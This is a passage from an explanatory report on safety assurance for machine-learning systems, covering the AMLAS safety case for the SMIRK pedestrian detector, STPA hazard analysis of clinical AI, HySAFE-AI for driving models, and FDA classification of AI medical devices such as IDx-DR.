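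### What the team had to work out for itself

AMLAS requires a measurable target but does not define what to measure. The detector draws a box around each pedestrian, and the simulator supplies the correct box. The team counted a detection as correct if the area shared by the two boxes was at least half the total area they covered. Under this rule, a box around only part of a person can count as a false detection, even though braking would be the right response. Borg and colleagues report that newcomers found this hard to grasp and that the team spent a lot of time agreeing on what the terms meant.

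Even "accuracy" needed a definition. It usually means the share of all answers that are correct, including correct answers of "nobody there". An object detector doesn't give a countable answer of that kind, since every empty patch of road would be one. The team divided the correct detections by the total number of images:

149,214 ÷ 158,066 = 94.4%.

But the published counts imply that only 152,186 of those images showed a pedestrian. SMIRK correctly detected the pedestrian in 98.0% of them, which is higher than the headline figure. Even a perfect detector would score only 96.3% by the same calculation, because the score depends partly on how many cubes and pyramids the team put into the test set. If more than 7% of the test images had contained no pedestrian, no detector could have reached the target.

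The training data caused a different problem. A simulated road contains only what somebody has placed there, without the dozens of non-pedestrian objects that appear in a photograph of a real street. The team had to add images of cylinders before the network could distinguish people from simple shapes. Borg and colleagues consider it an open question how to specify such counterexamples for simulated data.

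The team needed several attempts to build the safety cage. When they gave the second network the whole image, there was too much background relative to the small object that mattered. Cutting out the detected object and stretching it to a standard shape worked better. The network was still unreliable at close range, so the team turned it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

AMLAS has good reason to leave all this open, because it covers different kinds of models, and a rule about overlapping boxes would be useless to someone building a model for kidney failure. As a result, two teams could follow the method faithfully, both report "93% accuracy", and mean different things by it.

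The checking was also less independent than the method's terms suggest. Engineers from Infotiv, a Swedish company, led the model's verification. Infotiv had no part in developing the model, but it was a partner in the project and its engineers co-authored the safety case. The case went through academic peer review, but no outside assessor had to accept or reject SMIRK. Industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the information about who had contributed what, which would make it harder for an assessor to know whom to question.

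### Whether a completed pattern shows safety

Developers can complete some parts of an AMLAS argument by showing that they did something, such as keeping a log or holding a review. Other parts need a result that could have turned out badly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* makes a related distinction between arguments that infer safety from following recognised standards and arguments based on risk or on causes. A safety case that consisted only of logs and reviews would show little more than that the developers had followed AMLAS.

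SMIRK's case does contain results, and Borg and colleagues published them in enough detail to compare with the requirements. Under one requirement, SMIRK may miss a pedestrian two or more times in at most 1% of sequences of five consecutive images. The table of results, however, gives the limit as 3%. The team measured 2.3% and recorded a pass, although this result fails the requirement as written.

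Removing the safety cage would not solve the problem:

| | Limit in the written requirement | Without safety cage | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences with two or more misses | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| False detections per image | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

SMIRK meets only the first limit without the cage and only the second with it. Neither version meets all the written requirements, despite the safety case's conclusion that the complete system does.

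The sequences also show whether misses occur together, which average accuracy does not measure. SMIRK missed the pedestrian in about 2% of the images that showed one. If those misses were independent, only about 0.37% of sequences would contain two or more. The actual share is six times as high, so misses tend to occur in the same sequences. This clustering matters more for emergency braking than the average does, because one missed image wastes a tenth of a second, but a run of them could use up the whole stopping distance.

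Across all distances, adding the safety cage increased the number of images with a missed pedestrian by 2,762. All of the extra misses happened within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved the construction worker. The complete system missed him in 3.8% of the images in which he appeared, compared with 0.13% for the woman in business clothes. One possible explanation is that the safety cage was trained on images of three people in casual and business clothes, and treated work clothes as a sign that the object was not a person. Missing people in work clothes is especially dangerous because road workers are often close to traffic.

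SMIRK braked for the construction worker in all four of the main system tests that included him, so these figures don't show that it would have hit him. But one of its requirements is to identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance, and a thirtyfold difference is at least a reason to doubt that it does. Borg and colleagues consider the requirement met. The requirement sets no numerical limit, so an assessor who disagreed could not point to one that SMIRK had exceeded.

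A completed pattern is therefore not enough to show safety, even when the team completing it is careful and open. The pattern did break a vague claim ("SMIRK is safe") into smaller ones, some of which an outsider can find to be false by reading two tables. It worked best where the team had written down a number in advance, and worst where the requirement had no limit or the limit had no connection to a tolerable risk.

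Developers have to claim that their test platform is representative of the equipment on which the model will run, but Hawkins and colleagues do not develop this important part of the argument. This caused little trouble for SMIRK, which runs only in a simulator. Putting it in a real car would require making that argument from scratch, and Borg and colleagues expect that the work on data and deployment would change the most.

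### Filling in patterns with language models

A pattern still leaves its user with a lot of writing. Odu (2024), in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, mentions an air traffic control case that could run to more than 500 pages and refer to 400 documents. Odu tested whether two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, could instantiate patterns themselves. In the fullest version of the task, a model received a pattern written as logical statements, along with facts about a system and a worked example, and had to write the finished case. The test systems included an underwater vehicle and an infusion pump.

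Odu measured how closely the output matched cases written by people, using exact matches, overlap in wording and similarity in meaning. The models could produce cases that followed the patterns, but they had trouble with some of the relationships between the parts of a case and fell short of human experts. Odu recommends that people and models share the work. Both models are now far behind the best available, so newer models would probably score higher.

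Higher scores would not answer the main question, because all three measures are based on resemblance to an existing text. A language model that reproduced SMIRK's safety case word for word, including the mistaken 3% limit, would get a perfect score. It would be more useful to plant such errors in a safety case and test whether the model finds them.

Odu also adapted AMLAS by hand for the part of Baidu Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, that predicts the paths of other road users. Odu then had a language model generate the same case. The argument covers scoping, safety requirements and deployment, but omits the stages on data, learning and verification, which produced the figures on sequences and on the construction worker in SMIRK's case. Odu's version is therefore better evidence that the patterns fit another kind of component than that the component is safe.

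### Arguments above and beside the model

AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct, and some of the same researchers have since worked on the larger argument that has to justify them. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) joins three levels of argument, covering ethics, the whole system and the model. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded.

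SMIRK has no such case, but it can illustrate what each level would add. Its safety cage reduces ghost braking but causes it to miss more pedestrians, most of them construction workers. Whether it is acceptable to protect drivers in this way is an ethical question that no accuracy figure can settle. The whole-system argument would have to establish how often SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, given that the radar can fail and the driver may not be paying attention. That limit would determine the detector's target, replacing the 93% borrowed from an example, and the argument about the model would then have to show that the detector meets it.

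The layout is modular, with separate arguments for purpose-specific models, such as a pedestrian detector, and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. They are separate because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot complete even the first stage of AMLAS, as there is no surrounding system to supply the requirements. The developer can still argue about the model's abilities and safeguards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes templates for such arguments, built by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute.

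An organisation that builds a product on the model still needs its own argument about the whole system. McDermid and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the BIG argument, say nobody can judge the risk or benefit of a general ability, such as autonomy, without considering a specific application. For example, a model that can act on its own might be used to search for signs of cancer or to produce pictures of cats.

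Modules should make it possible to replace a model without rewriting the entire safety case, but this only works if the argument for the model establishes what the rest of the case relies on. Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose model to summarise patients' records. The model's developer may have shown that it refuses to help with cyberattacks, while the hospital needs to know how often it leaves an allergy out of a summary. The developer cannot test for this without knowing about the hospital's records, and the hospital may assume that a model with a safety case has already passed such a test. Both could then complete their arguments even though nobody has checked for missing allergies.

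## Hazard analysis that starts from a particular system

A hospital would be less likely to overlook allergies missing from a summary if its safety analysis began with its own routine: who requests the summary, who reads it, and what the doctor does next. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method that starts this way. It comes from the work of safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who proposed a new account of accidents in the early 2000s. She focuses on dangerous interactions between people, machines and software, which can occur even when no part fails.

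### The four steps

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, summarise the procedure before applying it to AI:

1. *Name the losses and hazards.* A loss is damage to something that the people affected value, such as a patient's life or privacy. The analyst lists the hazards that could lead to each loss, and draws a boundary around whatever the designers can influence. A roofing firm can put up a barrier on the roof it is repairing, but not on the house next door.
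2. *Draw the control structure.* This is a diagram of controllers (people, organisations or machines that make decisions) and the processes they control. Arrows pointing down are control actions, such as orders and commands. Arrows pointing up are feedback. Each controller has a way of deciding and a picture of what is going on, known as its process model.
3. *List the unsafe control actions.* For every control action, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to leave it out, to take it wrongly or needlessly, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
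4. *Find the loss scenarios.* The analyst asks why a controller would act that way. Its picture of the situation may be wrong, feedback may be missing, its decision rule may be poor, or a part may have broken. Safety requirements then aim to prevent each scenario or limit the damage.

These steps do not depend on the technology, so they suit an aircraft as well as a hospital ward, but every finding they produce is about one system. STPA sets the same questions for all uses and leaves all the answers to the application, so it specifies far less in advance than IEC 61508 or AMLAS. Only a completed analysis contains claims that an assessor could find false.

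### A sepsis alarm, from loss to scenario

One of the three systems that Rismani and colleagues analysed is meant to warn doctors about late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection that premature babies can catch from their surroundings after the first week of life. The early signs resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests often confirm the infection only when it is advanced, so doctors tend to prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, which can harm the baby. A Dutch hospital was developing the system, a linear model, to predict the infection before a doctor would suspect it. At the time of the study, the model ran in the background for research, and no doctor acted on its output.

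The analysis lists five losses: the infant's life or health, time, the reputation of the doctors and hospital, the patient's privacy, and quality. The rest of this example covers only the first.

The example identifies three hazards within the boundary "clinical use": the physician misunderstands the model's output, wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, or diagnoses sepsis too late. It then analyzes the late diagnosis.

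If physicians are free to ignore the alarm, the physician is at the top of the control structure diagram and has two control actions: ordering a blood culture from the laboratory, and diagnosing and treating the infant. The alarm is then feedback. If the hospital requires physicians to use the system, the alarm moves above the physician and becomes a third control action, even though the model is unchanged.

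**Unsafe control actions.** With the alarm as a control action, the analysis produced twelve, four for each row of this table:

| Control action | Missing | Wrong or needless | Badly timed or too frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician orders a blood culture | No test when the infant needs one | Test without good reason | Too late, or too early |
| Physician diagnoses and prescribes | No treatment when the infant has sepsis | Treatment based on a misreading | Too late, or too early |
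| System raises the alarm | Silence when the risk is high | False alarm | Too late, or so often that physicians stop responding |

**Loss scenario.** The physician may order the test too late because they have come to treat the absence of an alarm as a sign of low risk. That belief is part of the physician's process model. Whenever the alarm is late, the belief is false, and the infant gets worse while the physician waits for a warning.

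The model could meet its accuracy target throughout, and the physician could respond promptly to every alarm. An audit of the model alone might therefore find nothing wrong.

**Requirements.** Rismani and colleagues leave the detailed writing of requirements outside their guideline, so these two are invented:

- The display shall show when the system last calculated the infant's risk and whether any data were missing.
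- The hospital shall record the time from the first noted symptom to the test order, and shall switch the alarm off if the median time is more than 30 minutes longer than before the alarm was introduced.

An assessor can check both, but would learn much more about harm from the second. It would also be hard to infer from the model's error rate, because it concerns what physicians do when the model gives no alert.

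To continue, a reader would repeat the last two steps for the other eleven unsafe control actions. The guideline suggests that an analyst can usually find two to five scenarios for each, so this diagram could yield 24 to 60 scenarios in total.

### What three systems had in common

Rismani and colleagues chose systems whose developers or users they could talk to, and which differed in technology and in how much people controlled them. The lead author carried out the analyses, with comments from the co-authors and checks against the literature and expert opinion. Each system had three boundaries, which made nine control diagrams in all.

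| | Sepsis alarm | Insulin delivery | Storyboarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Linear model | Reinforcement learning (the program learns from rewards) | Text-to-image models |
| Who decides in use | Physician | The algorithm | Artist, within limits set by filters |
| Examples of hazards in development | Mislabelled or unbalanced training data | Doses too large or too small in simulation | Harmful images, or too little variety, in the training data |
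| Examples of hazards in use | Late diagnosis, needless antibiotics | Wrong dose, or a physician who cannot monitor the patient | Spread of false or harmful content |

Many of the details are specific to one system. The training data for the sepsis alarm might contain signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis, such as an extra test. A model could use these signs to predict sepsis very well, but its alarm would come after the doctor had already thought of it. In the insulin system, analysis of the device found 17 unsafe control actions, all of which involved too much or too little insulin. The patient had no direct way to correct the pump or the algorithm. For the image generator, analysis found 22 unsafe control actions in the preparation of training data alone. Several arose because the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements delivered them to the product team late or not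 at all.

Rismani and colleagues found three recurring types of unsafe control action: malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of communication between people. They also describe recurring scenarios, including missing feedback between teams, users who misunderstand what the system can do, and models whose abilities change faster than the safeguards around them.

From these they wrote a guideline called PHASE, which keeps STPA's four steps and adapts each to AI. Under PHASE, analysts should count losses such as privacy and fairness as well as injuries. They should draw boundaries around the work of developing and using a model, because developers control the data and design but not exactly what the model learns. A component may be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another, as with the sepsis alarm. Analysts should also look for scenarios in which retraining,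 an update or a new use makes old protections inadequate.

### How far three cases can carry a guideline

Three cases are enough to refute a universal claim. The insulin diagram, for example, shows that an AI model is not always a tool under human control. The three cases also show that the four steps can be carried out on quite different kinds of AI.

The three systems provide much less evidence about how common a problem is. Even if they had been a random sample, a problem present in only 37% of AI systems would appear in all three about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). They were not a random sample. Two are medical, and all three had people willing to explain them. Choosing dissimilar systems does help, since a problem found in both a linear model and an image generator is unlikely to depend on the technology.

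A bigger difficulty is that analysts using STPA are meant to look for missing feedback and wrong process models, so finding both in every case is partly a result of the method. The scenario about changing abilities is more informative because it was not on the original checklist, but it has less support. The published summaries of loss scenarios for the sepsis alarm and the insulin system contain no example of a model that changes after release. It is sensible to ask about such changes, and many AI products change through updates, but these analyses are weak evidence that the scenario recurs.

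The sepsis and insulin systems were also still at the research stage, so there was no record of accidents in clinical use to compare with the predicted hazards.

### Looking inside a driving model

STPA can treat a model as one box in a diagram. This makes sense when a physician stands between the model and the patient, but a self-driving car may have nobody in that position. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025) examines the model's internals. It adapts failure modes and effects analysis and fault trees to "end-to-end" driving models, which turn camera images into a driving path without separate programs for seeing and planning. All five authors work at Nvidia, which makes chips and software for self-driving cars.

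They combined parts of two published models, GAIA-2 and GenAD, into a reference design on paper. For each part of the design, they started with a general AI failure, matched it to a traditional prompt such as "incorrect value", and described what it would look like on the road. For example, "hallucination" becomes a phantom pedestrian, and "temporal reasoning failure" becomes a wrong prediction of how another car will move in a snowstorm. The general list of failures is meant to serve other industries too, with only the concrete descriptions changing.

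Each failure then gets three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The wrong prediction in the snowstorm scores

9 × 7 × 4 = 252,

which ties for the highest result. Pitale and colleagues then add protections, including a monitor that looks for unfamiliar situations and uncertain predictions, and a separate check that rejects physically impossible manoeuvres. With checks on the consistency of predictions, the snowstorm failure falls to 9 × 7 × 1 = 63.

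The whole improvement comes from lowering the detection score from 4 to 1, the best possible. The table makes the same reduction to 1 for all eight failures. These scores are expert judgement, and no test of the monitor supports them. Some are also odd. For outdated training data, only the detection score improves, although the proposed remedy is to keep updating the data, which should make the problem rarer. A learned monitor and the model it checks could also both fail in snow if neither was trained on enough examples of it, which would be a common cause failure.

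The analysis is more convincing as a way to decide what to test. An assessor knows better what to look for in a simulator when the hazard is called a "phantom pedestrian" rather than a "hallucination". But the result may not apply to another model. According to *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a camera failure causes one end-to-end model, ST-P3, to produce noisy hallucinations but leaves another, UniAD, with no detections, a failure that a safeguard against phantom obstacles would not address.

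HySAFE-AI also requires access to the model's architecture, which a company that buys a sealed model may not have. STPA requires less access, and a 2025 paper by Mylius has already applied it to the most capable general models, but Pitale and colleagues consider STPA less suited to failures inside large, opaque models. The two methods find different problems. HySAFE-AI would miss a physician who relies on the absence of a sepsis alert, because it scores the parts of the model. STPA diagrams the ward, so it would miss a part of the model that calculates the wrong risk.

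### Cost and the choice of analyst

The case studies' lead author spent 10 to 12 hours applying STPA to each of the storyboarding system's three boundaries, or 30 to 36 hours in total. That is little time for a medical device but a lot for a small app. Gathering the information took additional time, and for storyboarding it required eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. Rismani and colleagues offer templates and a worked example to reduce the effort, and suggest starting with a small diagram. They accept that companies without the time or incentive for safety work are still unlikely to adopt the method.

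The result also depends on the analysts, who decide which losses count and whom to include in the diagram. The sepsis analysis leaves out nurses and parents for simplicity, although a nurse may well be the first to notice that a baby is unwell. Rismani and colleagues reply that the method at least makes such choices visible, and recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their results. This visibility helps here because anyone who knows a hospital ward can notice that the nurse is missing, but it helps less when only an insider would recognise the omission. The diagrams also show orders and feedback better than they show shared decisions or social pressure.

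### Language models as analysts

Language models could reduce the work by drafting the scenarios. *From Output to Process* (Morozumi and Hayashi, 2025), a KICSS conference paper, tested how well 23 models did this for a real system called CrossConnect. The system paired up 28 participants over five rounds in a Japanese television broadcaster's project, and one developer ran it from a home office. Unlike the sepsis alarm, it had a record of past problems, including a bug that left some participants with few matches or none.

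Every model received the same description of CrossConnect and request for 25 specific incident scenarios, with six aspects of AI safety to consider. Each model did the task three times, for a total of 1,725 scenarios across all models. An expert counted a scenario as a hit if it matched a documented incident, and as unusable if it contradicted the description, was too abstract or was out of scope.

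The hit rate ranged from 58.2% for Llama 4 Maverick Turbo to 9.3% for o4-mini. Measures of style, such as varied vocabulary and complex sentences, had almost no relation to it. Morozumi and Hayashi attribute the gap to how the models approached the task, and sort them into three groups. The averages below follow from their published results:

| How the model appeared to begin | Models | Average hit rate | Range | Average share unusable |
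|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the given system into people, data flows and technologies | 5 | 47% | 33–58% | 5% |
| Filling in preset categories, such as privacy and fairness | 12 | 38% | 25–48% | 14% |
| Brainstorming general risks, such as "malware", and fitting them to the system later | 6 | 22% | 9–31% | 30% |

Morozumi and Hayashi call the first approach "systematic top-down" and the last "bottom-up divergent", but these labels describe the reasoning within one analysis. Starting from the given system is still a bottom-up way to build frameworks.

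The difference between the groups is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish its cause. For 15 of the models, the expert inferred the approach from the scenarios themselves. Specific scenarios were taken as a sign of the first approach, and they were also more likely to score well. Morozumi and Hayashi acknowledge this risk of circularity. For the other eight models they had logs of the reasoning, and the groups ranked in the same order, with averages of 48% and 37%, and 31% for the only brainstormer. However, all three models in the best group were versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, so the advantage might come from something else those models share. A better test would be to instruct the same model to begin in different ways, which Morozumi and Hayashi suggest as future work.

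The scoring was consistent but not always easy to defend. When the expert re-scored 173 scenarios three months later, nearly all the judgements stayed the same. The scoring guide excludes an intruder on the developer's home Wi-Fi as a general IT problem, but the paper praises Llama 4 Maverick Turbo for suggesting malware on the developer's home PC, even though both would expose the same participants' data. The ranking is now of little use because much stronger models have replaced those in the test.

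### Knowing when the list is complete

A model can have a high hit rate without finding most of the incidents. A model that described the matching bug in 25 different ways would score 100% and miss every other incident. To measure coverage, Morozumi and Hayashi would have had to count how many distinct recorded incidents each model found. A serious hazard that had not yet caused an incident would also add nothing to the score.

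STPA offers a limited kind of completeness. An assessor can check that the analyst asked all four questions about every arrow in the diagram, and can reject an analysis that skipped one, but this check can't find arrows missing from the diagram. PHASE also recommends identifying four to six losses, and never more than ten. This keeps the work manageable, but an eleventh loss could still be important.

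Comparing independent analyses can give a rough estimate of how many hazards have been missed. Suppose one analyst finds 12 hazards, another finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second analyst has found 8 of the first one's 12, or two thirds. If that is also the second analyst's success rate for hazards in general, there are about 10 ÷ ⅔ = 15 in total. The two lists together contain 14 different hazards, so about one is still missing. This estimate is probably too low, because analysts with similar training tend to overlook the same hazards.

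Even a complete list can go out of date. PHASE tells analysts to revise their work when the control structure changes, which can happen without any change to the software. If the Dutch hospital required physicians to act on its alarm, a false alarm, now only misleading feedback, would become an instruction they needed a reason to disregard.

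## US medical devices: rules drawn from one approved device at a time

Rismani and colleagues based their voluntary guideline on three systems. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often generalises from a single medical device to rules that bind every company that later wants to sell a similar one. European medical-device rules instead start from general requirements for all devices.

### The first device and the ones after it

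US law sorts medical devices into three classes. General controls, such as keeping records of complaints, are enough for class I, which includes eye charts. Class II devices usually must also meet special controls, which are requirements written for one category of device. Class III is for the riskiest devices, which normally need a full application for approval.

A new kind of device starts in class III by default, even if it is fairly harmless. To have it reclassified, the company can file a De Novo request, which includes a description of the device, its benefits and risks, and data on its performance. Under FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021), the device goes in class II if general controls aren't enough but the agency knows enough to write special controls that would provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The written order classifying the device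 also creates a category for later devices.

Makers of those later devices can use an easier route called 510(k), in which they must show that their product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, known as the predicate. They don't need to file another De Novo request or a full application, as the FDA explained in an order on a spray that stops bleeding. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, the predicate determines which special controls apply and what evidence the maker needs to show equivalence.

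FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices then on the agency's list, or 96%, had come through 510(k). A lot therefore depends on what the FDA learned from the few devices that came first.

### The trial of IDx-DR

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can eventually cause blindness, but early treatment can often prevent the loss of sight. IDx-DR is a program used in primary care clinics that analyses two photographs of each eye to detect whether a patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist, without needing a doctor to interpret the images. IDx-DR was the first autonomous AI diagnostic system that the FDA authorised, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*.

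The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, describes the trial, in which the company enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. The people who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. A professional then took more detailed images with a different camera, and three expert readers graded the disease by majority vote without seeing the program's answers.

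Both the program and the readers reached a result for 819 patients:

| | Readers found disease | Readers did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR positive | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| IDx-DR negative | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that the program detects, was 173 ÷ 198 = 87.4%. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease that it clears, was 556 ÷ 621 = 89.5%. The targets, set in advance, were 85% and 82.5%. The trial could easily have failed, since five more missed patients would have put sensitivity below its target.

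The margin was thin, because the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.9% to 92.9% and the true figure could be somewhat below 85%. The readers did not complete grading for another 35 patients. If all of them had the disease, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, but that assumption is extreme because only about a quarter of the other patients had the disease.

The FDA summary attributes the targets, including the 85%, to expected enrolment and regulatory requirements, not to a tolerable number of people losing their sight. It argues separately that a missed case is tolerable because retinopathy progresses slowly and later screenings may still catch it. This argument wouldn't work for a disease that can blind someone within a week.

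### What became a rule

The company filed its request on 12 January 2018, and the FDA granted it 89 days later. The new category, "retinal diagnostic software device", covers software that screens for any retinal disease, although the trial concerned only one.

FDA reviewers identified three risks for the whole category: false positives, false negatives, and operators who fail to take good enough pictures. The measures they chose to reduce each risk became the special controls. The eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations, contains the full list. The next table compares the main controls with what the company did for IDx-DR.

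| Required of every device in the category | Particular to IDx-DR |
|---|---|
| Clinical data on sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, with confidence intervals | 87.4% sensitivity and 89.5% specificity |
| Testing under the expected conditions of use | Adults with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, in primary care |
| Evidence of how much results vary with the user and the camera | Topcon NW400 camera; 99.6% agreement when operators photographed 24 patients ten times each |
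| A training programme, and tests of its effect on users | Four hours for complete beginners |
| A protocol for deciding which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The company's own protocol for changes to its algorithm |
| Warnings, and a summary of the trial, on the label | A warning that IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma |

An assessor can check most of the left column. For example, a study without confidence intervals fails. But the regulation sets no minimum for sensitivity or specificity, so a program that detected only 60% of cases could satisfy this list. The FDA would have to reject that program when comparing it with the predicate device.

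Leaving the numbers out is reasonable because a suitable minimum depends on the disease and the patients. Even for a single program, the share of positive results that are correct depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. In the trial, that share was 73%. In a clinic where only 10% of patients have the disease, 100 of every 1,000 patients would have it, and the program would detect about 87 of them. Of the 900 without it, about 94 would get a false alarm. Only 87 ÷ (87 + 94) = 48% of positive results would be correct.

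### Reusing the category

AEYE-DS, a competitor, entered the category in November 2022. Innolitics lists it for the same patient group and the same Topcon camera. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients in total, so its makers did not rely on IDx-DR's trial alone.

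Evidence from a device's original trial can also support a later version. In 2021 the FDA cleared a version of IDx-DR with an updated user interface. According to Innolitics, the company tested the software and checked that untrained operators could still take good pictures, but it submitted no new clinical data and referred to the original trial.

A new camera was a bigger change. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a version for a cheaper, handheld camera that takes one picture per eye, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. The company ran a new study at eight primary care sites in 2023, with FDA input on the design. The camera works much like a railway application condition, because the original evidence holds only for the kind of pictures used in the trial.

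### Whether comparisons drift

The standard objection to 510(k) is that each device needs to resemble only the previous one, so the last in a long chain may have little in common with the first. *Left to Their Own Devices* traces a 2008 test for identifying where a tumour originated back to software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders, and from there to a 1995 screening test for illegal drugs. Their common feature was a computer program that compared samples with a database.

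A comparison also passes on any faults in the predicate. It can show that a new device adds no hazards and works at least as well as the predicate, but this gives little assurance if the predicate was poor. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices use a predicate that its maker had recalled.

The predicate for an AI device has rarely gone through first-of-its-kind (De Novo) review. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* identified 141 primary predicates for the AI devices cleared in 2024. Of these, 137 had come through 510(k) and four through De Novo. Fifty of the 141 did not use AI.

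The best reply is that special controls apply to every device in the category. The maker of a retinal screening program still has to supply clinical performance data however long the chain becomes, and nobody could use the category to sell a tumour test. This limits the kind of drift that produced the 2008 test.

It does less to prevent a gradual decline in performance. A trial the size of IDx-DR's has an uncertainty of about five percentage points either way, so it can't reliably detect that a new program is two points worse than its predicate. If five successive programs each had this hypothetical two-point drop, sensitivity would fall from 87% to 77%, even though each program looked equivalent to the one before. The FDA could prevent this by comparing every new program with the original trial, or by setting a minimum performance level for each disease.

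### Waiting for an applicant, and learning from the neighbours

The FDA can't create a category until a company applies with a new device. That first company has to design a trial before the special controls exist, and its competitors then get a list of what to provide. The review itself can be quick, as IDx-DR's took less than three months. It takes longer for a company to come forward with a product, enough evidence and a reason to go first.

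The other problem is that lessons may stay in the category that produced them. A 2016 rule for devices that detect strabismus, or misaligned eyes, is in the same part of the eCFR as the retinal software rule. It explicitly requires a representative group of patients and a comparison with a clearly defined reference standard, such as a full eye examination. The retinal rule doesn't state either requirement, although IDx-DR's trial had an excellent reference standard. The older strabismus rule lacks the retinal rule's requirements for confidence intervals and a protocol for technical changes.

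Some differences between categories are sensible. Training in retinal photography is irrelevant to a device that takes no photographs, and narrow categories let the FDA be so specific. But a clear reference standard matters for almost any diagnostic test. A company reading only the retinal rule wouldn't learn this, though FDA reviewers can still ask for a reference standard and guidance can recommend one more widely.

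### Evidence from recalls and trials

Recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product, provide some evidence of how well the system works. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices and found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, some more than once. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for company type, year and medical specialty.

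*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a sample of 903 devices, the recall rate was 7.8% without a clinical study and 2.6% with one. But the rate was also higher for products that combined software with hardware, at 12.1%, than for software alone, at 2.1%. A statistical model that accounts for this difference estimates that a typical device with no reported safety problems has a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, though both estimates are very uncertain. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, which may explain part of their larger effect. The two studies' samples also overlap heavily, so neither study should count as independent confirmation of the other.

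Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm. If a screening program wrongly clears a patient, the patient goes home without a referral, and it may be years before anyone notices the mistake.

Direct evidence of benefit to patients is scarce. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The search relied on links in FDA summaries, so it probably missed some trials. The study also counted accuracy studies as indirect evidence. By that standard, even IDx-DR's trial was indirect, because it did not measure whether fewer people lose their sight, the outcome that matters most.

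The recall studies are too weak to show that more clinical testing would prevent recalls, but they do show that FDA authorisation alone is a poor indicator of how thoroughly a company tested a device on patients. The special controls for retinal software require much more clinical testing than many AI devices appear to have had.

### Guidance for every AI device

The FDA's list had grown to 1,614 AI devices by its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The agency has also been writing general guidance for all of them. In January 2025 it published a draft on what companies should submit and how they should manage an AI device throughout its life. The draft is still not final, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the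 fiscal year that began in October 2026.

Guidance on changes to AI devices developed more from individual cases. In a predetermined change control plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make to a model, how it will test them, and what results would be acceptable. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new application. IDx-DR's protocol was more limited, because it only identified which changes would require a new application.

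The FDA accepted the first of these plans in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them and the agency issued formal guidance (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). A plan can be checked if it commits the company to a number, such as detecting at least 85% of cases after retraining. Each test should also use images that the model's developers have not seen, like the verification data in AMLAS.

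### Devices built on general-purpose models

As of September 2026, the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. However, the agency has given "breakthrough" status to at least two programs that draft reports on chest X-rays, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. This status speeds up development and review but is not permission to sell.

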